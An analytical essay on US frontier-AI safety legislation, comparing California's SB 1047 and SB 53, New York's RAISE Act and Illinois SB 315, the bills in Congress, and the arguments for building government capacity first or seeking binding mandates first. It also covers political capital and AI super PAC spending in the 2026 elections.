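New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The June version, like SB 1047, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

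Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows SB 53. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models and lowers the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill had also contained an audit requirement, which negotiators quietly removed under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

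New York still went beyond California in some ways. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to administer the law and charges large developers for the cost. The regulator can also write rules, so it can tighten the requirements without new legislation.

Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identified the yearly independent audit as its main advance on the California and New York laws. Much of the technology industry lobbied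 against the bill, but OpenAI, which had opposed audits during the debate on SB 53, supported it. Revanur attributed the change partly to pressure from OpenAI's employees and partly to the company's realization that fighting every AI bill was not working.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
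| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though the 2025 version had one | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
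| Start | Never took effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and let a thief run it. Laws in California and New York now count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, these two laws would not necessarily oblige the developer to tell the state.

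The sequence gives mixed evidence on whether a modest first law holds back later ones. Revanur argued that each state makes the next more confident, and Illinois fits her account. New York fits it less well, because Hochul had a weaker text to copy from California's law when she wanted changes.

Officials in California and New York can also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if it is roughly as strict or stricter. In New York, a developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. So if CAISI wrote suitable guidance on incidents, a state mandate could make a voluntary federal standard binding.

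### How the laws have worked

Only California's law, of the three, was in force during 2026, and the public cannot request the incident reports, whistleblower reports or summaries of risks from internal use that the state receives under it. The state's emergency office does not have to give legislators its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 1, 2027. So for most of the law's first year, the main public evidence of its effects was the frameworks and model reports that companies published.

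Most of the leading companies were already publishing documents of this kind. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. If Anthropic was right, the law's main benefit will be hard to observe, because it consists of cutbacks that companies decide not to make.

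A developer can comply with the law while disclosing little. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Musk's company xAI did so by publishing a framework that described its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do. The enforcement rules may even encourage vagueness, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

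New York may be able to demand more from January 2027. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York law requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. The state's financial regulator has the power to write rules and could specify how much detail is enough. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubted that a state financial agency could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the federal government.

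The Illinois audits should help show whether a developer follows its own framework. California and New York lack a clear way to verify this, as the law firm Akerman pointed out. But an auditor will find little if the framework is vague. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors could end up competing to be the least troublesome.

SB 1047 would have reduced this danger by having a state agency write binding rules on auditors' independence, and by fining auditors who broke them. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define those terms. Bullock thought the provisions were well designed for a state with limited capacity, but he preferred the licensing system in the draft Great American AI Act, which would also let federal officials set a minimum quality for safety frameworks.

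Revanur thought the main gain was that well-resourced states were building offices that could act quickly if Congress did not. Whether they can depends on hiring and budgets. She acknowledged that states often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker security for sensitive information.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed duties that go well beyond disclosure. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

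The bill would require participation in the testing but not a passing result. However, it would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI, with options for controlling superintelligence that could include nationalization. The bill has one sponsor from each party, which gives it some claim to broad appeal, but it has not become law.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, their bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits its sponsors regard as precursors. It would also pause advanced AI development and set up a federal department for AI. By November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Wiener did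 roughly the same in California, starting with a sweeping bill and then looking for a part of it that might pass. Casar, however, has yet to get a bill through either chamber.

The Trump administration has moved toward compulsory rules but has not adopted them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. Senior officials then talked of requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, Bullock noted. The executive order that followed in June set up voluntary testing instead.

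### Did SB 1047 have to fail for SB 53 to pass?

Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Revanur for the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in a heading of her summary that SB 1047 "had to fail so SB-53 could succeed". Revanur was more cautious, saying one could argue that the first bill was necessary for the second to pass in the way it did. She focused on what the first campaign had left behind. Encode and its allies had built a coalition of unions, actors and safety groups and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and legislators had grown used to the idea of regulating frontier AI. The bill had also caught the attention of Newsom, who responded by convening the commission whose report became the basis of SB 53.

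The commission is the best evidence for her account, because each step is on record. Newsom announced it on the day he vetoed the bill, and the Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the commission's recommendations. The earlier bill also made SB 53 look moderate. In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

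The rival explanation is that people changed their minds because AI had improved. Between the veto and SB 53, companies released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering and were much better at programming and science. Revanur agreed that the new models had made people in Sacramento anxious. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that the commission's report and testimony at their hearings reflected advances in what models could do, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That passage supports both explanations, since the report came out of the fight over SB 1047, while the advances happened independently of it. The White House's reaction to Mythos in 2026 also shows that a new model can quickly change the views of officials who had dismissed the risks.

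The Senate votes count against the idea that newer models were decisive. Senators gave final approval to the stronger bill, SB 1047, by 30 to 9 in 2024 and to the weaker one, SB 53, by 29 to 8 in 2025, so they were about as willing to pass one as the other. The governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, but SB 53 was a much lighter bill. He might have signed something like it in 2024 if the legislature had sent it to him. Right after the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and he thought a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

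New York's legislature also passed a strong bill, but Hochul negotiated it down and signed it. New York governors often sign a bill after the legislature agrees to amend it later, while a California governor must accept or reject the text as it stands. So asking for a lot may have helped in both states, and the failure in California may be partly due to the state's procedure. However, New York could draw on California's experience, so its outcome does not show what would have happened without SB 1047.

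The sponsors did not see the veto as useful at the time. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who later joined Encode, called it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that the California State Senate published that day. The evidence supports Revanur's claim that the SB 1047 campaign helped SB 53 pass, but not the stronger claim that SB 1047 had to fail. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, outside audits of frontier developers would have begun in January 2026, two years before the date Illinois has set.

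## What is the best argument for each order?

The case for building up the institute first rests mainly on uncertainty about which rules powerful AI will need. The case for mandates first rests on the incentives of companies racing one another and on doubt that Congress will return to the subject. The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

### The case for capacity first

The fullest version comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay by two members of the Institute for Law and AI. By "optionality" they mean that a government should keep as many choices open as it can. They start from four premises:

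1. AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to reduce them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will sooner or later need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build institutions that can provide good oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

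They conclude that governments should hold back on restrictive rules for now and spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on becoming able to regulate well. They would fund a given measure even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, because the stakes in the remaining 5 percent are so high.

They do not try to prove that transformative AI is coming, and their argument holds even if it is unlikely. In a shorter version from July, Bullock (2026) allowed 15 years instead of ten and thought even a small chance was enough. The date matters more to whether an institution could be ready in time.

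Winter and Bullock argue that governments predict technology badly, citing a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. Their AI example is SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. They say this made the threshold more or less obsolete. That is an overstatement, because the law would still have covered the largest American developers, but a fixed number in a statute can clearly miss models that matter. They propose letting an agency set and update the definition, as earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have done. The example therefore supports flexible mandates more than waiting.

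Hardly anyone in this debate denies that some oversight will come. The Commerce Secretary's June 2026 order, which made Anthropic suspend exports of two models, suggests that improvised oversight has already begun. That fits the essay's warning that an unprepared government will act crudely. But CAISI's testing seems to have had little influence on the order. Expert staff improve decisions only when officials want their advice or are required to hear it.

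The essay is right that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing. But it tends to assume that capacity accumulates once a government pays for it, and CAISI lost two heads between April and July 2026. A reader who replied to Bullock also doubted that an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will could build up an expert staff. The reply followed the Supreme Court's decision on June 29, 2026, to end the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry.

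The plan is weakest on what happens after the government has built its capacity. Funding an institute now and regulating later requires Congress to act twice, the second time perhaps in a hurry, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They set no trigger for the second law. They do recommend rules that take effect only when a stated condition arises, such as a model reaching some dangerous ability, but writing such a rule into law today would mean passing a mandate early.

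### What the capacity argument already makes compulsory

One of Winter and Bullock's top priorities is compulsory disclosure, so the system they propose is not purely voluntary. Companies would publish the less sensitive facts about their models and report the rest to a federal agency. Once these requirements were working, Congress would add audits by the government or an independent body.

They expect the burden to be small. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports on safety test results and the protection of model weights. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes to the details but did not object to the idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

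The essay calls it "a recipe for disaster" to rely on voluntary standards when billions of dollars are at stake. Mackenzie Arnold, head of US policy at the institute (LawAI), has since gone further. According to LawAI, she told an event on recent failures to contain AI agents that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", and she called for mandatory incident reporting.

Winter and Bullock want Congress to codify CAISI as the first step toward a federal system of evaluations, but they also want Congress to fund the center and widen its mandate. An office with $10 million to $20 million a year would fall far short of what they ask for. They think even Britain spends too little, though its institute gets several times as much. Bullock noted that Meta had offered top researchers pay packages worth ten figures. One package of $1 billion would fund the center for 50 years at the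 House bill's $20 million a year.

Their main reason for collecting information is to help the government regulate competently later, but the House bill would also limit how regulators could use what developers told the center. Advocates may still defend the bill as the best available, but it would provide only a small part of what the essay recommends.

The essay also addresses people who want much stricter rules. It argues that a treaty against frontier development, or a moratorium on data centers, would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. It says readers who disagree about the policy should still support capacity while continuing to campaign for more. Bullock acknowledged that such readers would find his plan inadequate, but he expected them to prefer it to the status quo.

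That is a good reason to support measures such as a better-funded institute, but a weaker reason to put them first, because a group can endorse one bill with little effort and spend nearly all its time on another. The argument also depends on a modest law leaving room for a stricter one.

Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency able to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials must supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals would give the government information but no new power over companies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers because, in their view, the government already appeared to be abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

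### The case for mandates first

Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, made one of the most detailed cases for going straight to mandates. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office with special powers to hire technical experts would have checked the audits and could have blocked a release if it found an audit unsatisfactory. CAIP published the first version in April 2024. A year later, it published a version designed to appeal to Republicans, which relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

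Green-Lowe explained his reasoning in an appeal for funds in spring 2025. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the advocacy group ControlAI have added an argument about how lawmakers hear modest requests. Put together, the case has these premises:

1. A developer can leave a voluntary scheme or ignore it, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
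2. Agencies get staff and money when the law gives them duties.
3. Congress seldom returns to a subject, so advocates should use its attention to get a law that binds.
4. Lawmakers who hear only modest requests conclude that the danger is modest.

If these are right, advocates should seek binding duties from the start and give bills on the institute a small share of their effort.

### Access, staff and the attention of Congress

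Green-Lowe wrote that OpenAI broke its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research and paid no financial price. He also thought outside testers had little bargaining power while companies could do without them. Most testers saw only a preview version of a model, and they often had to rush. If testing were legally required, they could insist on proper access and report all their concerns.

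Government testing has gone better than that example suggests. More developers have signed agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Britain's institute has found vulnerabilities without the power to compel access. Under a mandate, a company may do as little as the law allows, as xAI did with its safety framework in California. The government caused the worst disruptions to American testing in 2026, and a mandate on developers would not have prevented them.

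Still, companies can easily cooperate with a voluntary scheme while it costs them little. The strongest premise in the case for mandates is that a company might not cooperate when a finding would delay a valuable product. Winter and Bullock, the main advocates of building capacity, share Green-Lowe's doubts on this point.

Green-Lowe also expected a mandate to build up the office that would run it. He argued that if the government decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI research, it would not know who owned the necessary chips or which models counted as advanced, and would need at least several months to hire people and work this out. An audit law would make officials start hiring before an emergency. A mandate can also fund its own administration. New York will charge large developers for the office that administers its law, while a voluntary institute that charged its participants might soon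 lose some of them.

But a legal duty does not guarantee that an agency will have the staff to perform it, as the cuts at the National Center for Education Statistics showed. Britain's institute grew large without such a duty. An agency that must enforce rules before it has experts may also enforce them badly. Political support seems to matter more than a legal duty, although fees from developers would make an office less dependent on the yearly budget.

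Both camps believe Congress rarely acts and seldom undoes what it has done, but they draw opposite conclusions. Green-Lowe wanted a strong statute because, unlike an executive order, it would probably still be in force when the danger arrived. Winter and Bullock want to avoid early commitments because a bad regulatory system would be hard to correct.

The better lesson depends on the rule. A badly designed reporting duty creates some extra paperwork for companies, but a badly designed licensing test could keep useful models off the market for years or give dangerous ones official approval. The rarity of legislation is therefore a good reason to pass reporting and audit duties early, but a weaker reason to rush a power to block releases into law.

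Green-Lowe thought the movement had already wasted one opportunity. In spring 2023, warnings from prominent figures in AI alarmed Congress, but safety advocates had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one. He thought CAIP could leave bills to fund NIST's voluntary work mainly to groups such as ARI, because the bills had broad support and would probably pass once Congress turned to AI. So far, though, even the bills to codify CAISI have stalled.

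CAIP did not get its own proposals into law either. With about six full-time staff on average, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, such as one giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. It also endorsed about a dozen other bills and was the only listed supporter of one that would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories to check who buys synthetic DNA.

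Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. He had wanted a familiar, well-prepared plan ready for when a disaster or public pressure made Congress act, but CAIP closed before that happened. Its record is therefore weak evidence against seeking mandates first. It is better evidence that such a campaign is hard to fund, although CAIP's own hiring mistakes may also have put donors off.

On particular measures, the two proposals differ most over the power to stop a model.

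| Measure | Winter and Bullock | Green-Lowe and CAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes, once disclosure and reporting duties work | Yes, at once |
| Power to block a release | Not among their proposals for now | Yes, if an audit is inadequate |
| Emergency powers | No expansion, for fear of abuse | Yes, within set limits |
| Liability for harm | Legislatures should start reforms soon | Yes, including private suits over damage of at least $1 billion |
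| Easier hiring of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary federal work | Codify, fund and expand CAISI | Endorsed more money for NIST, but left it mainly to other groups |

### Do modest requests understate the danger?

Soares thinks timid proposals mislead politicians. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he asked why anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would propose annual reports. He argued that politicians can sense the mismatch and find it "fishy". He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. Afterward, he noticed Ted Cruz describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China, and JD Vance describing it as a way to protect established companies. Soares concluded that they had seen the bill as an attempt to control a normal young industry.

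A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares conceded that the episode fitted both views.

Later events support the friend's view of whether a bill will pass. California enacted a much weaker bill the following year, and it is hard to name an opponent of SB 1047 whom a stricter version would have won over. Soares also understated the bill when he described it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. Its final text would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

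His complaint fits the campaign for the institute better. A lawmaker who read the July 2024 letter to Congress would have learned that businesses needed reassurance about AI, but nothing about the risk of catastrophe. But fewer companies might have supported a franker letter, and their support was the main advantage of asking for a voluntary body.

Advocates can also speak frankly about the danger while making a small request. Bullock wrote that future systems might be able to cause human extinction, yet the same article recommended transparency rules and better hiring. He explained that his recommendations were modest because he was unsure which future was likely. That seems evasive only to someone who, like Soares, thinks the danger is already clear.

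Soares's best evidence for frankness came from a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for advance praise; five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised enough to reconsider what people in Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 did not show that frankness would have worked in 2023. When MIRI published the essay in June 2025, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

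ControlAI has tried the same approach directly on lawmakers. It wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies that would do this and then ask everyone involved in the democratic process to take a position on them. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, written by the plan's originator, reports early results from Britain. ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and in little more than a year 112 lawmakers had supported its campaign, even though policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation.

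A critic who replied to the article counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic searched for the views of five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that would stop companies from making a lot of money.

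The campaign has since gone beyond collecting signatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits it with helping to produce a cross-party amendment in the House of Commons in March 2026. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. Proposing an amendment is much easier than passing one, but this one would have created a strong legal power.

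Green-Lowe had a different experience in Washington. Congressional staff stared blankly when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, and the meeting soon ended, but they were interested in mandatory audits and invited CAIP back. The British and American accounts come from different countries and years, so neither refutes the other. ControlAI's results are good evidence that many politicians will listen to a frank account of the danger, but not yet that frankness gets stricter laws passed.

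### Pursuing everything at once

Sneha Revanur of Encode prefers to pursue both approaches at once. When 80,000 Hours asked her how legislation could work if human-level AI was only a few years away, she described a philosophy for very uncertain situations: "if you do everything, you will win." Encode has backed state safety laws, opposed federal efforts to override them and worked on whistleblower protections, and it wants CAISI to be well resourced.

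The Future of Life Institute has also pursued both binding and voluntary measures. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It urged governments to impose the pause if companies did not quickly agree to one. Sixteen months later it signed the letter asking Congress to write the voluntary testing institute into law.

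This approach is attractive because nobody can tell beforehand which campaign will succeed. Revanur acknowledged that Encode often puts a lot of resources into efforts and learns only afterward that they failed. Her approach makes sense if each new campaign adds more than it takes from the others and a defeat does no lasting harm.

She herself told 80,000 Hours that politics is "all about sequencing" and that advocates can make things worse by asking for too much too soon. She thought SB 1047 might have had some of that effect. Encode has since had success with a more cautious method, taking a safety practice that a few companies already follow and trying to make it compulsory for the whole industry. In effect, Encode is still seeking mandates first, but starting with the easiest ones.

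Encode has not tried to do everything with its own staff either. It began as a network of student volunteers and moved away from that model because organizing them took too much effort for the political results. So "do everything" works better as advice to a movement whose groups divide up the work than to a single group. Green-Lowe followed that logic when he left work on NIST's funding mainly to others and concentrated on audits.

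Even with such a division, donors have to decide which groups to support. ControlAI priced its own campaign in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The $50 million is two and a half times what the House bill would authorize for CAISI each year. Leading the Future, a political committee that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterm elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

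The groups also need time with many of the same congressional staff. CAIP met with most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter for 30 minutes, or roughly two hours a year. In that time it had to explain audits, chip tracking and emergency powers, often to people who had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

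## Does one campaign use up the influence the other needs?

Political capital is the goodwill, attention, money and staff time that advocates and their legislative allies can bring to a fight. If the supply is fixed and a fight over mandates uses it up, advocates have good reason to secure the institute first. If fights add to the supply, an early campaign for mandates might help the institute even if the mandates don't pass.

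### Two models of political capital

On one view, political capital is limited and every fight uses some of it up. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, applied this view to AI in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025). He thought safety advocates had done well in 2023 because politicians knew they understood little about AI and took the advocates for neutral experts. The fight over SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, helped to end that. Anyone could now look up which side an expert had taken, and a hostile politician could dismiss the expert for it. Each new fight would give opponents more material, so Leicht advised the movement to protect its political capital "at almost all costs".

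He listed some victories he considered poisoned, including another California campaign like the one for SB 1047 and efforts to get the most out of safety policies that had survived from 2023, such as the work of the AI safety institutes. So a person can accept the stock model and still doubt that advocates should codify the institute first.

The rival view is that each campaign builds coalitions, skills and name recognition that help with the next one. Sneha Revanur of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, told 80,000 Hours that the campaign for that bill gave her group "coalition muscle" that helped a year later, when California passed SB 53.

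If the stock model is right, a hard fight should drive allies away, make lawmakers avoid the subject, and make even a mild bill harder to pass. The carry-over model predicts that the groups that fought will return with new allies and need less effort to get a hearing, so that even a defeat leaves them stronger than if they had never fought.

### Who supported both campaigns in 2024

The October 2024 letter asking Congress to codify the institute, which SIIA posted, has 66 signatories. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists 39 supporters, including the three sponsors. Only four organizations appear to be on both lists: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, the research group FAR AI, and CivAI, which seems to be on the California list as the Civic AI Security Program. Anthropic is a fifth if its support for a later version of the bill counts. The committee's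 list predates the final amendments, so a few other signatories may have endorsed the bill afterward.

More of the letter's signatories resisted SB 1047 than supported it. Among the signatories, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three trade associations (the Consumer Technology Association, SIIA and TechNet) had opposed the bill. A fourth trade association, BSA, had opposed it unless legislators amended it.

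Because the overlap is small, the campaign for SB 1047 probably used up little of the institute's support. Most of that support came from companies and trade groups that had not used any influence on behalf of the California bill. They also signed alongside the bill's sponsors on October 21, three weeks after the veto. This doesn't fit easily with a simple stock model of influence, in which a bitter fight should have made such cooperation harder.

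But signing requires almost nothing of a company, and some companies may have had their own reasons to sign. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI had argued that SB 1047's focus on national security made the subject more suitable for federal action. A company that held this view could consistently support a voluntary federal institute and oppose a state mandate.

The carry-over model fits the next California bill better. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. By then the supporters included labor unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly committee that analyzed the bill. Leicht had advised against such a campaign only months earlier, but it produced a law, and neither New York nor Illinois avoided the subject afterward.

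### What runs out and what can grow

Staff time is limited, so an Encode lawyer who spends a week on an audit clause cannot spend that week on the institute's budget. Volunteers are a poor substitute for staff, as Encode found with its student network.

Legislators' time is just as limited, but the two campaigns compete for it only when they approach the same legislature. California's SB 1047, for example, took up none of Congress's committee hours. A campaign for a state mandate still draws on the same advocates and donors as one for a federal institute, but when both campaigns target Congress, they also need the attention of the same few members and their staff. The case for choosing between them is therefore much stronger when both are in Congress than when one is in a state legislature.

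Goodwill is harder to classify, because a fight can destroy it with one group and create it with another. *A Coalition For The Future*, which Leicht wrote after a conference of AI researchers and policy people in autumn 2025, describes how the fight over SB 1047 still affected people who agreed on much else. Many liked the idea of a bargain between safety advocates and supporters of faster development but suspected the other side would cheat. This is Leicht's impression of private conversations, but it fits the stock model.

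Encode's clash with OpenAI in 2025 shows both effects. During the final negotiations over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief in the case. OpenAI called the subpoena routine. Encode's staff worried that their messages and conversations with legislators would leak, and had to take security precautions in the middle of a campaign. But Calvin's public account got six million views, and Revanur thought it introduced Encode to many people in AI who had never heard of it. She then issued a conciliatory statement because she expected to meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every future state bill. The next year OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law, though Revanur did not claim that her restraint was the reason.

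Advocates can gain allies, but not all of them will help with every bill. Encode and ARI have brought together conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, singers and actors to oppose federal limits on state AI laws. Revanur acknowledged that people with different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common plan. A mother who joined to protect a state law on chatbots may have no interest in a testing center's hiring rules.

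Public attention has grown most of all. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaign ads included messages about holding tech companies accountable. For 2020 to 2024, it found only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against large tech companies, and the comparison is uneven because the 2026 count also includes messages about AI and data centers. Even so, Leicht saw little hope in 2025 that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but many of them did campaign on AI in some form.

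Most of the ads, though, tied tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption. In November, 56 percent of voters told pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named government corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*). When Blue Rose Research had voters rate 39 issues earlier in the year, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th. A politician who wants to please these voters can oppose a data center without taking a position on model testing.

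Attention could also hurt the quieter campaign to codify the institute. Leicht argued in 2025 that Congress passes some bills because few people notice them, and that such bills must be modest enough that neither party gains by fighting over them. The codification bills fit this description. Attention has not hurt them so far. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote in June 2026 came two days after the country's most expensive election fight over AI to that point.

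### The opposition that mandates attracted

That fight was between super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Investors in AI launched the first large one, Leading the Future, in August 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act and California's was close to passing SB 53. Public First launched some months later to counter Leading the Future.

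In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, said the contest might not have happened without Anthropic's support for state safety laws. His group had opposed SB 1047, so he is not neutral, but the order of events supports him. The campaign to codify the institute drew no comparable opposition.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
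|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Large backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Competitive general-election races | Lost all three it chose | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). The company barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), so the $40 million overstates what the network could spend on candidates.

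Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Groups that favor AI safety laws spent about $19 million to support him, almost as much as the House bill would authorize for the federal institute in a year. Public First supplied most of the $19 million, and smaller allied groups probably supplied the rest. On June 23 Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

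Bores's defeat is weaker evidence of the influence of AI money than the spending totals make it seem. Lasher was already the favorite and had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that made $18 million on the side opposing Bores, so he did not have a large advantage in outside money. The industry did not get an opponent of regulation either, since Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda on AI and told both camps that he would not take his cues from them.

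Before the primary, Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress (Newsday, 2026). Kovacevich agreed that this was part of the purpose, since super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. After the vote, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety. Bores gained a national platform, and by September he was urging his party to settle on a position on AI, according to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026).

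The threat looked weaker still by November. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

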